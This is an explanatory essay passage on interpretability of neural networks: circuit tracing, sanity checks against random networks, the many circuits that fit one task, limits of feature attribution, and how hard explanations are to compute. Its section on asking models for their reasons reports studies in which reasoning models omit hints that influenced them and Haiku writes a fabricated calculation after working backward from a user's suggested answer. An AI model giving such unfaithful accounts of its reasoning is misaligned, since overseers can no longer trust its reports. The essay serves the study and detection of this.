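Two of their medical examples show the range of what can be traced. The first produced an explanation that a doctor could follow and dispute. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure. Haiku had to name one more symptom to ask about and chose visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that was not mentioned in the prompt. The pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by the blood pressure.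 When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile-duct problems it had also represented.

The other patient was a man with worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Haiku chose to ask about chest pain. Some features for heart failure received input from his symptoms, but those for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, received only weak input from anything in the prompt. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against the other.

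Tracing is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that each circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains one token, so at two hours per graph, tracing every token of a 300-token reply would take 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks. Nobody would trace them all, because most tokens are of no interest, but someone has to choose which ones matter before seeing the graphs.

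### Neurons instead of features, and machines that read the graphs

In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making the graphs on models whose weights are public (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers from several organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, then replicated and extended the work on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models.

Arora and colleagues, at the research organization Transluce and Stanford University, made a larger change by doing without the transcoder. They traced the Dallas question through the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Because neurons are the model's own parts, this avoids the transcoder's reconstruction errors, although the method still freezes attention when it scores the neurons. It found 257 neurons that mattered. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and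 sorted them into six groups, which matched the ones Anthropic had found in a different model. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the way the group's label suggested.

But that simple explanation uses only 23 of 257 neurons, and a person chose them partly because they were easy to describe. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for people to interpret easily.

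Transcoders and pruned sets of neurons may be more similar than they look. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many features in 13 publicly available transcoders were close copies of single neurons. In late layers, these features accounted for more than half of the activations. Transcoders were better at reproducing what a layer adds to the residual stream and at picking out fine-grained concepts, but a pruned set of neurons was a more faithful substitute for the model.

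Much of the work in 2026 went into automating the interpretation of circuits, which people had done by hand. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that traces a circuit through neurons, groups those with similar causes and effects, and has language models describe each group. On the Dallas question, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Switching off a group that the system had labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent, so the label was informative. Switching off most of the other groups made little difference.

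The researchers also compared the system's descriptions, written by a language model, with those of a human expert. They had a language model predict each group's behaviour from its description. Its predictions of what activates a group were equally accurate with either set of descriptions. Its predictions of how a group affects the output had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values when it used the system's descriptions, and 0.65 when it used the expert's. The system's result is impressive, but a language model may find it easier to use descriptions written by another language model.

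In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a simpler method. They gave GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, a short description of each feature in a graph and asked it to sort the features into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a larger one, while a researcher would need one or two hours. GPT-5 mini found a group for the unstated middle step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing the groups it found made the right answer less likely, so it was not just guessing them from the question, which it had also seen.

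When Patel and colleagues tried arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. A label like "numbers and addition" would be true of nearly every feature in the 36 + 59 graph and would not show either route to the answer. Human readers also made mistakes. Anthropic's researchers at first thought that a feature for "6 plus 9" meant "the sum ends in 5". They could correct this because they could plot each feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but no such complete list exists for loan applications or symptoms.

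Other systems also run experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that takes one part of a circuit at a time, proposes what that part does, designs experiments to check, and revises its hypothesis. A language model then groups the parts by function. Such agents are hard to test fairly because the obvious test cases are circuits that people have already explained, and the agent's underlying model may have been trained on the published explanations.

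Researchers can also skip the graph. Arora and colleagues note that some teams train a language model to take another model's activations as input and describe them in plain language. Karvonen and colleagues call their version an activation oracle. A sentence is much more convenient for the reader than a diagram with dozens of parts, but the description is also the output of a neural network, and someone still has to check it against the model it describes.

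### Asking the model for its reasons

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so the easiest way to explain an answer is to read that working. It is hard to judge in general whether the working is faithful, but an experimenter can plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and a faithful account should mention it.

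On average across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had changed the answer. The figure for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was 39 percent. Reasoning that leaves out the hint may still be accurate in other respects. Like a person, a model can be influenced by a professor's opinion and still work through the question.

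The more favourable results that Mayne and colleagues reported in 2026 came from the prediction test. An explanation can pass this test without mentioning a hint if the new questions don't contain one.

Circuit tracing can sometimes show that a model reached its answer differently from how its written reasoning describes. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote down a cosine of 0.8, as though it had calculated it. The graph showed that the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's written reasoning led to the new one. On an easier problem based on the square root of 64, Haiku found the root to be 8 whatever answer the user suggested.

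The researchers had designed this example and had a good idea of what they would find. The graph also did not show why Haiku used the hint, because that depended on attention. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes to make such checks more systematic by tracing selected tokens in a model's reasoning and building a small graph for each sentence.

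All of these checks require the model to write out some reasoning. In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing any reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this ability grows as pretraining improves.

### From one output to the next

A successful trace shows some of the causes of one output, with evidence that those causes affected it. For the pregnant patient, the trace identified a diagnosis the prompt had not mentioned and the two facts that did most to suggest it, both of which a doctor reading only the answer would have had to guess.

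Researchers have to check each time how far this carries over to another patient. Some parts recur, such as a single neuron Arora and colleagues found that helps Llama name a capital. Changing its activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. Other parts are surprisingly specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them, so even choosing that word involved different features in different sentences.

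A correct trace of one decision can mislead people about another. In the loan network, someone who traced the approval of the applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2 would find that neuron B counted against the loan. They might then tell the applicant with an income of 5 and the same debt that B had counted against them too, but B is off for that applicant.

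## How can an explanation sound right and still be wrong?

An applicant who hears that neuron B counted against them can't tell that B was inactive. The people who produce explanations can make similar mistakes without knowing it. Burrell worried that anyone who explains why a spam filter made a decision adds a meaning the arithmetic doesn't contain. Such an explanation could read just as well as a correct one. Researchers can test for this by applying an explanation method to both a trained network and one that has learned nothing. If the explanations look much the same, they can't depend on what the trained network learned.

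### The bird that survived

An early version of this test concerned saliency maps, which shade each pixel of an image by how much it supposedly mattered to the classification. The simplest kind shows the gradient, or how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Another kind, guided backpropagation, does a similar calculation but discards negative values as it works backwards through the neurons.

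Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back. The gradient maps changed, as they should. The guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same however many layers they randomized. Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. People could still make out a bird in its maps after several blocks of layers were randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely.

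The bird in the saliency map came from the photograph. Integrated gradients and some related methods multiply each gradient by the pixel's value, or by its difference from a blank image. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the empty background has a value of zero, so the map is blank there whatever the network's weights are, and the rest of the map has the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

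In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so a network could only memorize each picture's label. Some maps still highlighted plausible parts of each digit. They point out that if a map stays the same when diagnoses are randomly assigned to CT scans, it doesn't explain anything about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Failing this test doesn't prove a method is useless. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. When an image contains only one object, a good map and an uninformative one may both highlight it. The study therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the right object, and its maps for a random network looked different.

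### Labelling the features of a random network

Language models needed the same test once researchers began using sparse autoencoders to find features and other language models to label them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on several open Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then read passages in which certain tokens were marked and, using only a feature's description, judged whether those were the tokens that activated the feature.

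In the largest model, descriptions of the random network's features scored about as well as descriptions of the trained network's features. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where the researchers gave each token a new set of random numbers every time it appeared, so the network no longer received the same input for "cat" each time.

That control suggests that readable features can come from the text itself. A random network still responds in much the same way each time it receives the same word, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for "cat", and the label "the word cat" would be accurate. But the label describes a regularity in the text that the network's random arithmetic has preserved. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, at every depth. In the trained networks, features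 in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. The researchers argue that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned, though they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's real activations with simulated ones and measured how much of the model's predictive ability the simulated activations restored. This test is harder to pass by accident, because a random network has no predictive ability to restore.

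Another control keeps the trained model and randomizes parts of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the dictionary at or near random values and trained the rest. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The trained parts could have partly compensated for the fixed ones, so the comparison is less stark than one with a random network.

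Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 invented features, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. All four autoencoder designs rebuilt the activations fairly well, capturing 71 percent of the variation. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, mostly the most frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

Some systems describe a model's activations in plain language. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined whether such a system needs the activations at all. For some tasks, the system could apparently have worked out everything in its descriptions from the model's input alone.

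### What the dead salmon saw

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. An analysis that was standard at the time found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations.

A scanner divides the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tests each one separately. If a test gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, 10,000 tests on pure noise will give about 500 false alarms. The researchers had left out the standard correction for running many tests, to show what could happen without it.

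In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux and colleagues argue that interpretability research has the same weakness and needs similar discipline. To illustrate this, they replaced the weights of BERT, Google's language model, with random ones and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several measures of its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive.

Correcting for the number of tests removes that particular result, but some effects are much too large to be false alarms and still say nothing about training. The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on many random versions of the network. If n of B random versions score at least as well as the real one, then

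p = (1 + n) / (B + 1).

A small p means that a network with random weights would rarely do as well as the real one. If none of 20 random versions matches the real network, p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If three match it, p is 4/21, or about 0.19, and an untrained network could easily have produced the finding.

Meloux and colleagues applied this to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of the real BERT told positive reviews from negative ones far better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of BERT, presumably because words such as "terrible" remain easy to tell apart after random processing. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions.

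The test can also confirm a finding. Probes on a small Pythia model estimated the locations of places from their names. Much of this information was already in the numbers that represent each name before the first layer, and random layers slightly degraded it. By the last layers, the probes did clearly better on the trained model than on the random versions, so training had added something.

Even a result stronger than those from the random networks shows only that the activations contain the information. For example, a probe can detect a review's sentiment in activations that the model never uses to judge sentiment. Meloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to state exactly what they are claiming, how uncertain it is, and which rival explanations they have ruled out. They worry most that many rival explanations may remain.

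### Eighty-five circuits for one small task

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author, looked for those rivals in networks small enough to search completely. The researchers trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, giving it 18 connections, which can be kept or removed in 262,144 combinations. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that did the task perfectly.

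They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical step. Even a single neuron can have more than one reading. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. Someone who counts anything above 0.5 as "on" will say the neuron computes "or", while someone who draws the line at 1.5 will say it computes "and". Both readings fit all the data. Each perfect circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings, for a total of 45,543 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

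Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. "Exclusive or" can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues took two such algorithms and checked whether changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect as changing the neurons matched to it. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

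Larger networks had even more circuit readings. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000, which is an undercount because the search skipped the densest circuits. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but many explanations remained. In the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits.

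In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Unlike a toy network, which has far more neurons than its task requires, a language model arguably has to use its neurons economically. GPT-2's task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom were at the café, and Tom gave the key to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. They searched for a circuit that could do this with all the model's other connections set to zero, then searched again, penalizing any connection they had already used.

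The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4 percent of the total, and both gave the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections. The researchers also found a circuit with just three connections, and when they ruled out any one of the three, they still found another good circuit.

A search this flexible may partly build circuits that work rather than find the ones the model relies on, because choosing between two names is an easy test and there are enormously many ways to pick a thousand connections from some 32,000. Circuits with different parts can also amount to the same explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and concluded that they were functionally interchangeable. This finding is more useful for learning what a model does with the names than for learning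 which parts do it.

### Credit that says nothing about what to change

People who receive an explanation of an automated decision are more likely to see a list of inputs than a circuit. Each input has a number beside it showing how much it contributed to the decision. Researchers call these numbers feature attributions, and two widely used methods for producing them are SHAP and integrated gradients.

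In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied all methods with two properties that sound like common sense. SHAP and integrated gradients have both. First, the numbers a method assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for some reference cases. Second, if a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, the number for each input depends only on that input's own effect.

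Suppose two lenders score applicants on income alone, and both give a reference applicant with no income a score of 0. The first lender's score equals income. The second lender's score rises to 7 at an income of 4, then drops by 2 for each further unit. An applicant with an income of 5 scores 5 with either lender. Because income is the only input, any method whose attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score must attribute +5 to income in both cases. But a slightly higher income would raise the first lender's score and lower the second's, so an applicant who sees only the +5 can't tell whether earning more would help.

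Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any input of a reasonably flexible model, which includes most neural networks. Take someone who uses only the attribution to decide whether a model's score is rising or falling. Call their chance of being right about a falling model the specificity, and their chance of being right about a rising one the sensitivity, taking the worst case over all such models. Then

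specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss gives 0.5 + 0.5, so it does as well as the best possible use of the attributions. The same limit applies to deciding whether a small change in an input matters. A doctor might want to check, for example, that a hospital's watermark on an X-ray doesn't affect the diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival because its attributions were close to zero, but attributions close to zero don't show that.

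The theorem covers the worst case, and explanation methods might work better on networks trained on real data, so the researchers tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing on both kinds of question. Simpler methods that measure only the effect of small changes, such as the gradient, did better on some tabular datasets but no better than guessing on images.

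The result has limits. The +5 correctly describes how the applicant differs from the reference case, so it misleads only people who take it as advice. In a linear model such as Burrell's spam filter, attributions show the effect of changing an input. In any smooth model, the gradient gives the effect of a very small change. Anyone who can run the model repeatedly can also test a change without attributions, by raising the applicant's income and seeing what happens to the score.

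### Would people notice?

Readers of an explanation might catch some of these mistakes. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested this with 59 people and a simulated AI that judged whether someone near a railway line was in danger. To explain each judgment, the AI showed five other images that supposedly activated it similarly. If all five shared the original's background, this suggested that the AI was relying on the background and might miss danger elsewhere. An introductory video had warned participants that images could be too similar for this reason.

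Over 128 trials, participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. Each feature either matched the original in all five images or varied among them.

| Feature | Rating when it matched | Rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants gave the AI higher ratings when its explanations were consistent about things that matter to danger. They should have preferred varied backgrounds, but on average they had no clear preference. Forty of the 59 rated explanations with matching and varied backgrounds within five points of each other, 14 preferred matching backgrounds and only five preferred varied ones. When the distance varied, which suggested that the AI was ignoring it, participants gave higher ratings if the background matched.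 They therefore favored explanations which suggested that the AI was attending to the background instead of the danger.

Müller and Klausing suspect that participants answered an easier question, whether the background affects the danger, and ignored the background because it doesn't. Some may also have noticed the repetition but not seen it as a reason to lower the rating. The participants were not railway experts, and real explanations might prompt more suspicion. But real flaws would also be harder to see, for instance if every image happened to show sunny weather.

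Written explanations raise the same problem. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants rated whether an explanation helped them understand how an AI reached its answer. For the AI's own written reasoning, 56.5 percent of ratings were favourable, the lowest share for any type of explanation. Participants gave the highest ratings to explanations that a model had generated separately, after the answer. The more an explanation convinced people that an answer was right, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers.

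*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in written reasoning. People who noticed an error trusted the model much less, while those who missed it trusted the model about as much as they trusted one with sound reasoning. Missing steps were the hardest errors to detect. An explanation of the loan that includes neuron A but omits neuron B has a missing step, and a reader could not tell that from its wording.

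### Can experiments sort the good from the bad?

A researcher could accept all of this and still argue that nobody needs a single true explanation. Physicists use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation of classical mechanics, whichever is convenient, because the two make identical predictions even though they describe the world in different terms. On this view, an explanation of a network is good if people can use it to predict what the network will do and work out how to change it. Méloux and colleagues consider this view reasonable.

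Experiments can eliminate explanations. Meloux and colleagues give a minimal example in which two neurons, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, as does one containing only B. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. But if A alone were responsible, switching it off would change the output from 1 to 0. In the real network the output stays at 1, because B is still on. That rules out the explanation with A alone, and the same experiment on B rules out the other, leaving only the circuit with both neurons.

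The choice of experiment matters, though, because a method can pass an intervention test without having found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries scored 0.73 on a standard test of whether people can use features to make targeted edits to a model's answers, and fully trained ones scored 0.72.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives a clearer example. A small version of Qwen3 answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased questions and for new ones. Results like these could lead many researchers to call the 12 selected neurons the capital-city neurons.

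Yavuz then replaced the 12 neurons' activations with their activations on other capital questions, and the lead barely changed. The activations were nearly the same whatever the question was, so there was no sign that the neurons held information specific to Paris. Disabling neurons can stop a network from answering correctly even if they don't store the answer.

A more demanding test is to predict which wrong answer will appear. Anthropic's researchers did this when they replaced Texas with California and got "Sacramento". Yavuz used riddles with an unstated middle step, such as one about *The Lion King* that requires the model to think of Simba to reach the answer, Scar. For each riddle, he copied in the activations of 12 selected neurons from a simpler question whose answer was the middle step. In three small models, this made the reply begin with the middle step in 26 of 32 riddles. Copying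 the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. In one model, four neurons were enough to change the answer from Scar to Simba. The full group tipped the model's scores toward the middle step in 28 riddles. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce this effect alone. This was more common when the model had low confidence in its original answer. Copying activations from an unrelated riddle also removed most of the right answer's lead, so part of the effect was general disruption.

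An engineer can rely on those four neurons to change the answer to the *Lion King* riddle. They may be little use for anything else, since the groups of neurons kept their effect when Yavuz rephrased a riddle but had much less effect on other riddles. The four neurons also don't show where the model stores the idea of Simba.

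## Could a decision have no explanation that a person can understand?

Some neural network decisions may have no explanation that a person can understand, so when an explanation fails a test, the better one that researchers usually look for may not exist. A full printout of the arithmetic is always a faithful account of the decision, but there may be no faithful account that is also short enough for a person to take in and stated in concepts that the person has or can learn.

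People can disagree about all of these conditions. A borrower may have ten minutes to study an explanation, while an engineer may have ten years. Some people will accept an account that is right in 99 cases out of 100, and others won't. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that any function is interpretable in principle, but their definition doesn't limit how much the user might have to learn first.

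People who call a decision inexplicable may mean that there is no explanation a person can understand, that nobody could find one in a reasonable time, or only that nobody has found one yet. Factoring illustrates the second claim. If a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, anyone given the primes can check them by multiplying them on a computer, but no known method would find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Neuron 4e:55 may illustrate the third. For six years the best description of it was "cats and cars", but if Cammarata is right, it was a V-shape detector all along.

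### More policies than descriptions

The best argument that some decisions have no short explanation relies on counting. Suppose a lender asks applicants ten yes-or-no questions. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a lending policy approves or refuses each one. That makes 2^1024 possible policies, a number with 309 digits.

There are 2^1001 − 1 strings of up to 1,000 bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. Each string can describe at most one policy, so together they cover fewer than one policy in 8 million. A plain list of a policy's 1,024 decisions takes 1,024 bits, so almost no policy has a description that is at least 24 bits shorter than the list. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) states the general rule that at most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions have a description of k bits or fewer.

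Better concepts don't remove this limit. A new word can make some policies quicker to state, but each string of bits can describe only one policy, so the number of policies with short descriptions stays within the same limit. New concepts help only if they shorten the descriptions of policies that people care about.

Allowing some mistakes doesn't help much either. Always giving the more common answer gets about half of a random policy right, and Rao shows that for nearly all random policies, no short description gets even three quarters right. With ten questions, the proof covers descriptions of up to about 170 bits. Rao states the result for descriptions almost as long as the full list, but that can't be correct. A description could list 512 of the decisions and give the more common answer among the rest for all the others. This takes 513 bits, plus a note on how to read them, and gets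 at least 768 of the 1,024 decisions right. However, it explains very little, because it mostly copies half the list.

So the overwhelming majority of policies have no short explanation. The argument doesn't show that a trained network ever computes such a policy.

### How much structure does generalization guarantee?

Nobody can learn a random policy from examples, because knowing the decisions on some applicants does not help predict the rest. Trained networks, however, are often right about cases they have never seen. Suppose a network trains on 200 of the 1,024 possible applicants and then gets the other 824 right. Random guessing would achieve this about once in 2^824 attempts. If two people have the same training program and agree on the order of the applicants, one can send the other the whole policy with 200 answers instead of 1,024. A policy that a network can learn from so few examples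 is therefore very far from random.

But this guarantees only a description about as long as the training data. For the digit recognizer that Goworek and colleagues trained, the description would include 60,000 images. Someone could use it to rebuild the network, but it wouldn't explain why the network classifies a particular image as a 9.

A network's size limits its complexity too, whether or not it generalizes. Burrell's recognizer has 1,850 weights, which take up 29,600 bits at 16 bits each. Even if its 64 input pixels could only be black or white, a table of its answers would have 2^64 rows, or about 18 billion billion. The weights describe that table in far fewer bits than it has rows, which is impossible for a typical function of 64 inputs. It is still unknown whether those 29,600 bits could be shortened to a page. Counting the possible sets of weights doesn't settle this, because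 many sets compute the same function. Reordering the 25 hidden neurons alone gives about 1.6 × 10^25 versions with identical outputs.

Rao's "complexity gap theorem" shows that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must disagree with it on at least one input. This doesn't settle whether a person could understand a decision, because one disagreement among 10^30 possible images may not matter. The theorem also measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs, not by its number of weights. The loan network, for example, has six weights but reduces to one rule that never disagrees with it. No general method can calculate the length of the shortest program for every function, so years of failing to simplify a large network wouldn't prove that it can't be simplified.

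Most networks also give similar outputs for similar inputs. This smoothness should make them easier to describe, but it doesn't guarantee a short explanation. Rao considers an explanation that divides the inputs into small boxes and gives one output for each box. If each input is divided into ten ranges, two inputs need 100 boxes, but 64 pixels need 10^64. Some smooth functions are this complicated, while others, such as the average brightness of the pixels, take one line to state.

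Barbiero and colleagues rely on a stronger assumption, common in machine learning, that a few variables can replace the raw inputs without losing anything relevant. If ten yes-or-no concepts captured everything that mattered in an image of 100 black-or-white pixels, the table of decisions would have 1,024 rows instead of about 10^30. That is still as many rows as the lender's table has, and the lender's policy could be as arbitrary as 1,024 coin tosses even if all ten of its questions were meaningful.

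### How hard is it to find a reason?

A decision may have a short explanation that is too hard to find. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how much work it takes to answer certain questions about a single decision by a model with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. One of these questions is which inputs form the smallest set that settles the decision, whatever the other inputs are. In their example, a journal's system rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its content.

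For a linear model such as Burrell's spam filter, this set is easy to find. Suppose a filter has invented weights of 5 for "our", 4 for "click", 2 for "free" and −6 for "meeting", and labels an email spam if the total is at least 2. An email that contains every word except "meeting" scores 11. Adding "meeting" would lower the score by 6, and removing the other words would lower it by 5, 4 and 2. A program can rank these facts by their effect and select them in that order until the selected facts guarantee a spam verdict. The absence of "meeting" isn't enough, because an email with none of the four words scores 0. If "our" is also present, the score can't fall below 5, so those two facts are enough.

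Ranking works here because each word has a fixed effect. It doesn't work in a network with hidden layers, so a program may have to test one combination after another. In an image of 64 black-or-white pixels, there are about 151 billion ways to choose ten pixels, and for each choice there are about 1.8 × 10^16 ways to fill in the other 54. Barceló and colleagues compared linear models, decision trees and multilayer networks on three such questions.

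| Question about one decision | Linear model | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k inputs reverse it? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle it? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Can k or fewer inputs settle it? | easy | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Easy" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the answer to an NP-complete problem is yes, someone with the right hint can confirm it quickly. For example, a changed application that reverses the decision proves that such a change exists. But nobody knows a method that finds such hints quickly in every case, and a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. For coNP-complete problems, the right hint lets someone quickly confirm a no, as when one counterexample shows that a set of inputs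 doesn't settle a decision.

Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems (read "sigma-two-p") are believed to be harder still. Even someone who has guessed the right ten pixels must still check that no way of filling in the other 54 would change the result. Computer scientists generally assume that no fast method exists for any of these classes, as do Barceló and colleagues when they compare the models.

Linear models aren't easier to analyze than neural networks on every question. If someone fixes a few inputs and asks how many ways of filling in the rest would produce a yes, an exact count is as hard for a linear model as for a network, though easy for a decision tree. The ranking also doesn't measure whether people understand the answers. Barceló and colleagues present their measure as a way to test common beliefs about interpretability and don't claim it is the right definition.

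Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding a small set of inputs that decides a network's answer is hard even when the network has only one hidden layer. They also found that finding a circuit of limited size that reproduces a network's answer to one input is NP-complete, and that finding one that agrees with the network on every input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Both searches remain hard even if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size.

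A less ambitious search is quick. The full network gives the right answer, and a network with every neuron removed presumably doesn't. If a program removes neurons in a fixed order, at some point removing one more must break the circuit. The program can test the halfway point, keep the half of the list that contains such a change, and repeat. With 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten tests. The resulting circuit works and contains at least one necessary neuron, but it may also include many unnecessary ones. Adolfi and colleagues think current automated methods often find circuits of this kind, which would help explain why the methods' results vary so much.

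Removing neurons one at a time until no single removal is safe can stop too early. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network that combines its parts by "exclusive or" and always outputs its second input. One part supplies that input directly. Two other parts both supply the first input, so they cancel each other out. A circuit made of these three parts breaks if any one of them is removed, but if the cancelling pair is removed together, the remaining part still gives the correct output.

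### Why hard in general may be easy in practice

All these results concern the worst case. On the usual assumptions, they rule out a fast method that works for every network. The proofs rely on networks being able to encode difficult logic puzzles, so a method that explained every network quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly. A network trained to read digits may not contain such a puzzle. Programs also solve many large NP-complete problems in practice, because the problems people need to solve often have structure that the programs can use.

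In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) examines which parts of an image a trained digit classifier could ignore without changing any of its decisions. The classifier reads 16 blocks of the image, each with four possible values, which gives 4.3 billion possible inputs. Checking which blocks can be ignored is hard for arbitrary programs, but this classifier is a decision tree, which divides the inputs into regions with one prediction each. A program can compare the regions without visiting every input. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve the classifier's decisions on 510 test images, but preserving its decisions on all possible inputs took 15.

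The same result shows that a successful search may still find a long explanation. Simas got an exact answer, but it was nearly the whole image. We can't tell from how hard a search is whether a short explanation exists.

Hadad and colleagues studied real neural networks by joining a circuit to the full network so that both receive the same image. They then used verification software to prove that the two outputs stay close for every image in a small region around a chosen image. They found circuits with this guarantee in several standard vision networks, while circuits checked only on sample images could fail after tiny changes to the input. These networks are far smaller than language models, and the guarantees cover only small regions. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find in general, but think the evidence so far is against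 it.

### Opaque to whom?

Proofs about computing time apply to any investigator, human or machine, but philosophers have been more interested in what a particular kind of being can know. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) describes a stronger form of the opacity discussed earlier. A process is essentially opaque to someone if the kind of being they are prevents them from ever knowing everything relevant about it. A calculation that is essentially opaque to people might therefore be transparent to a being with a much larger memory.

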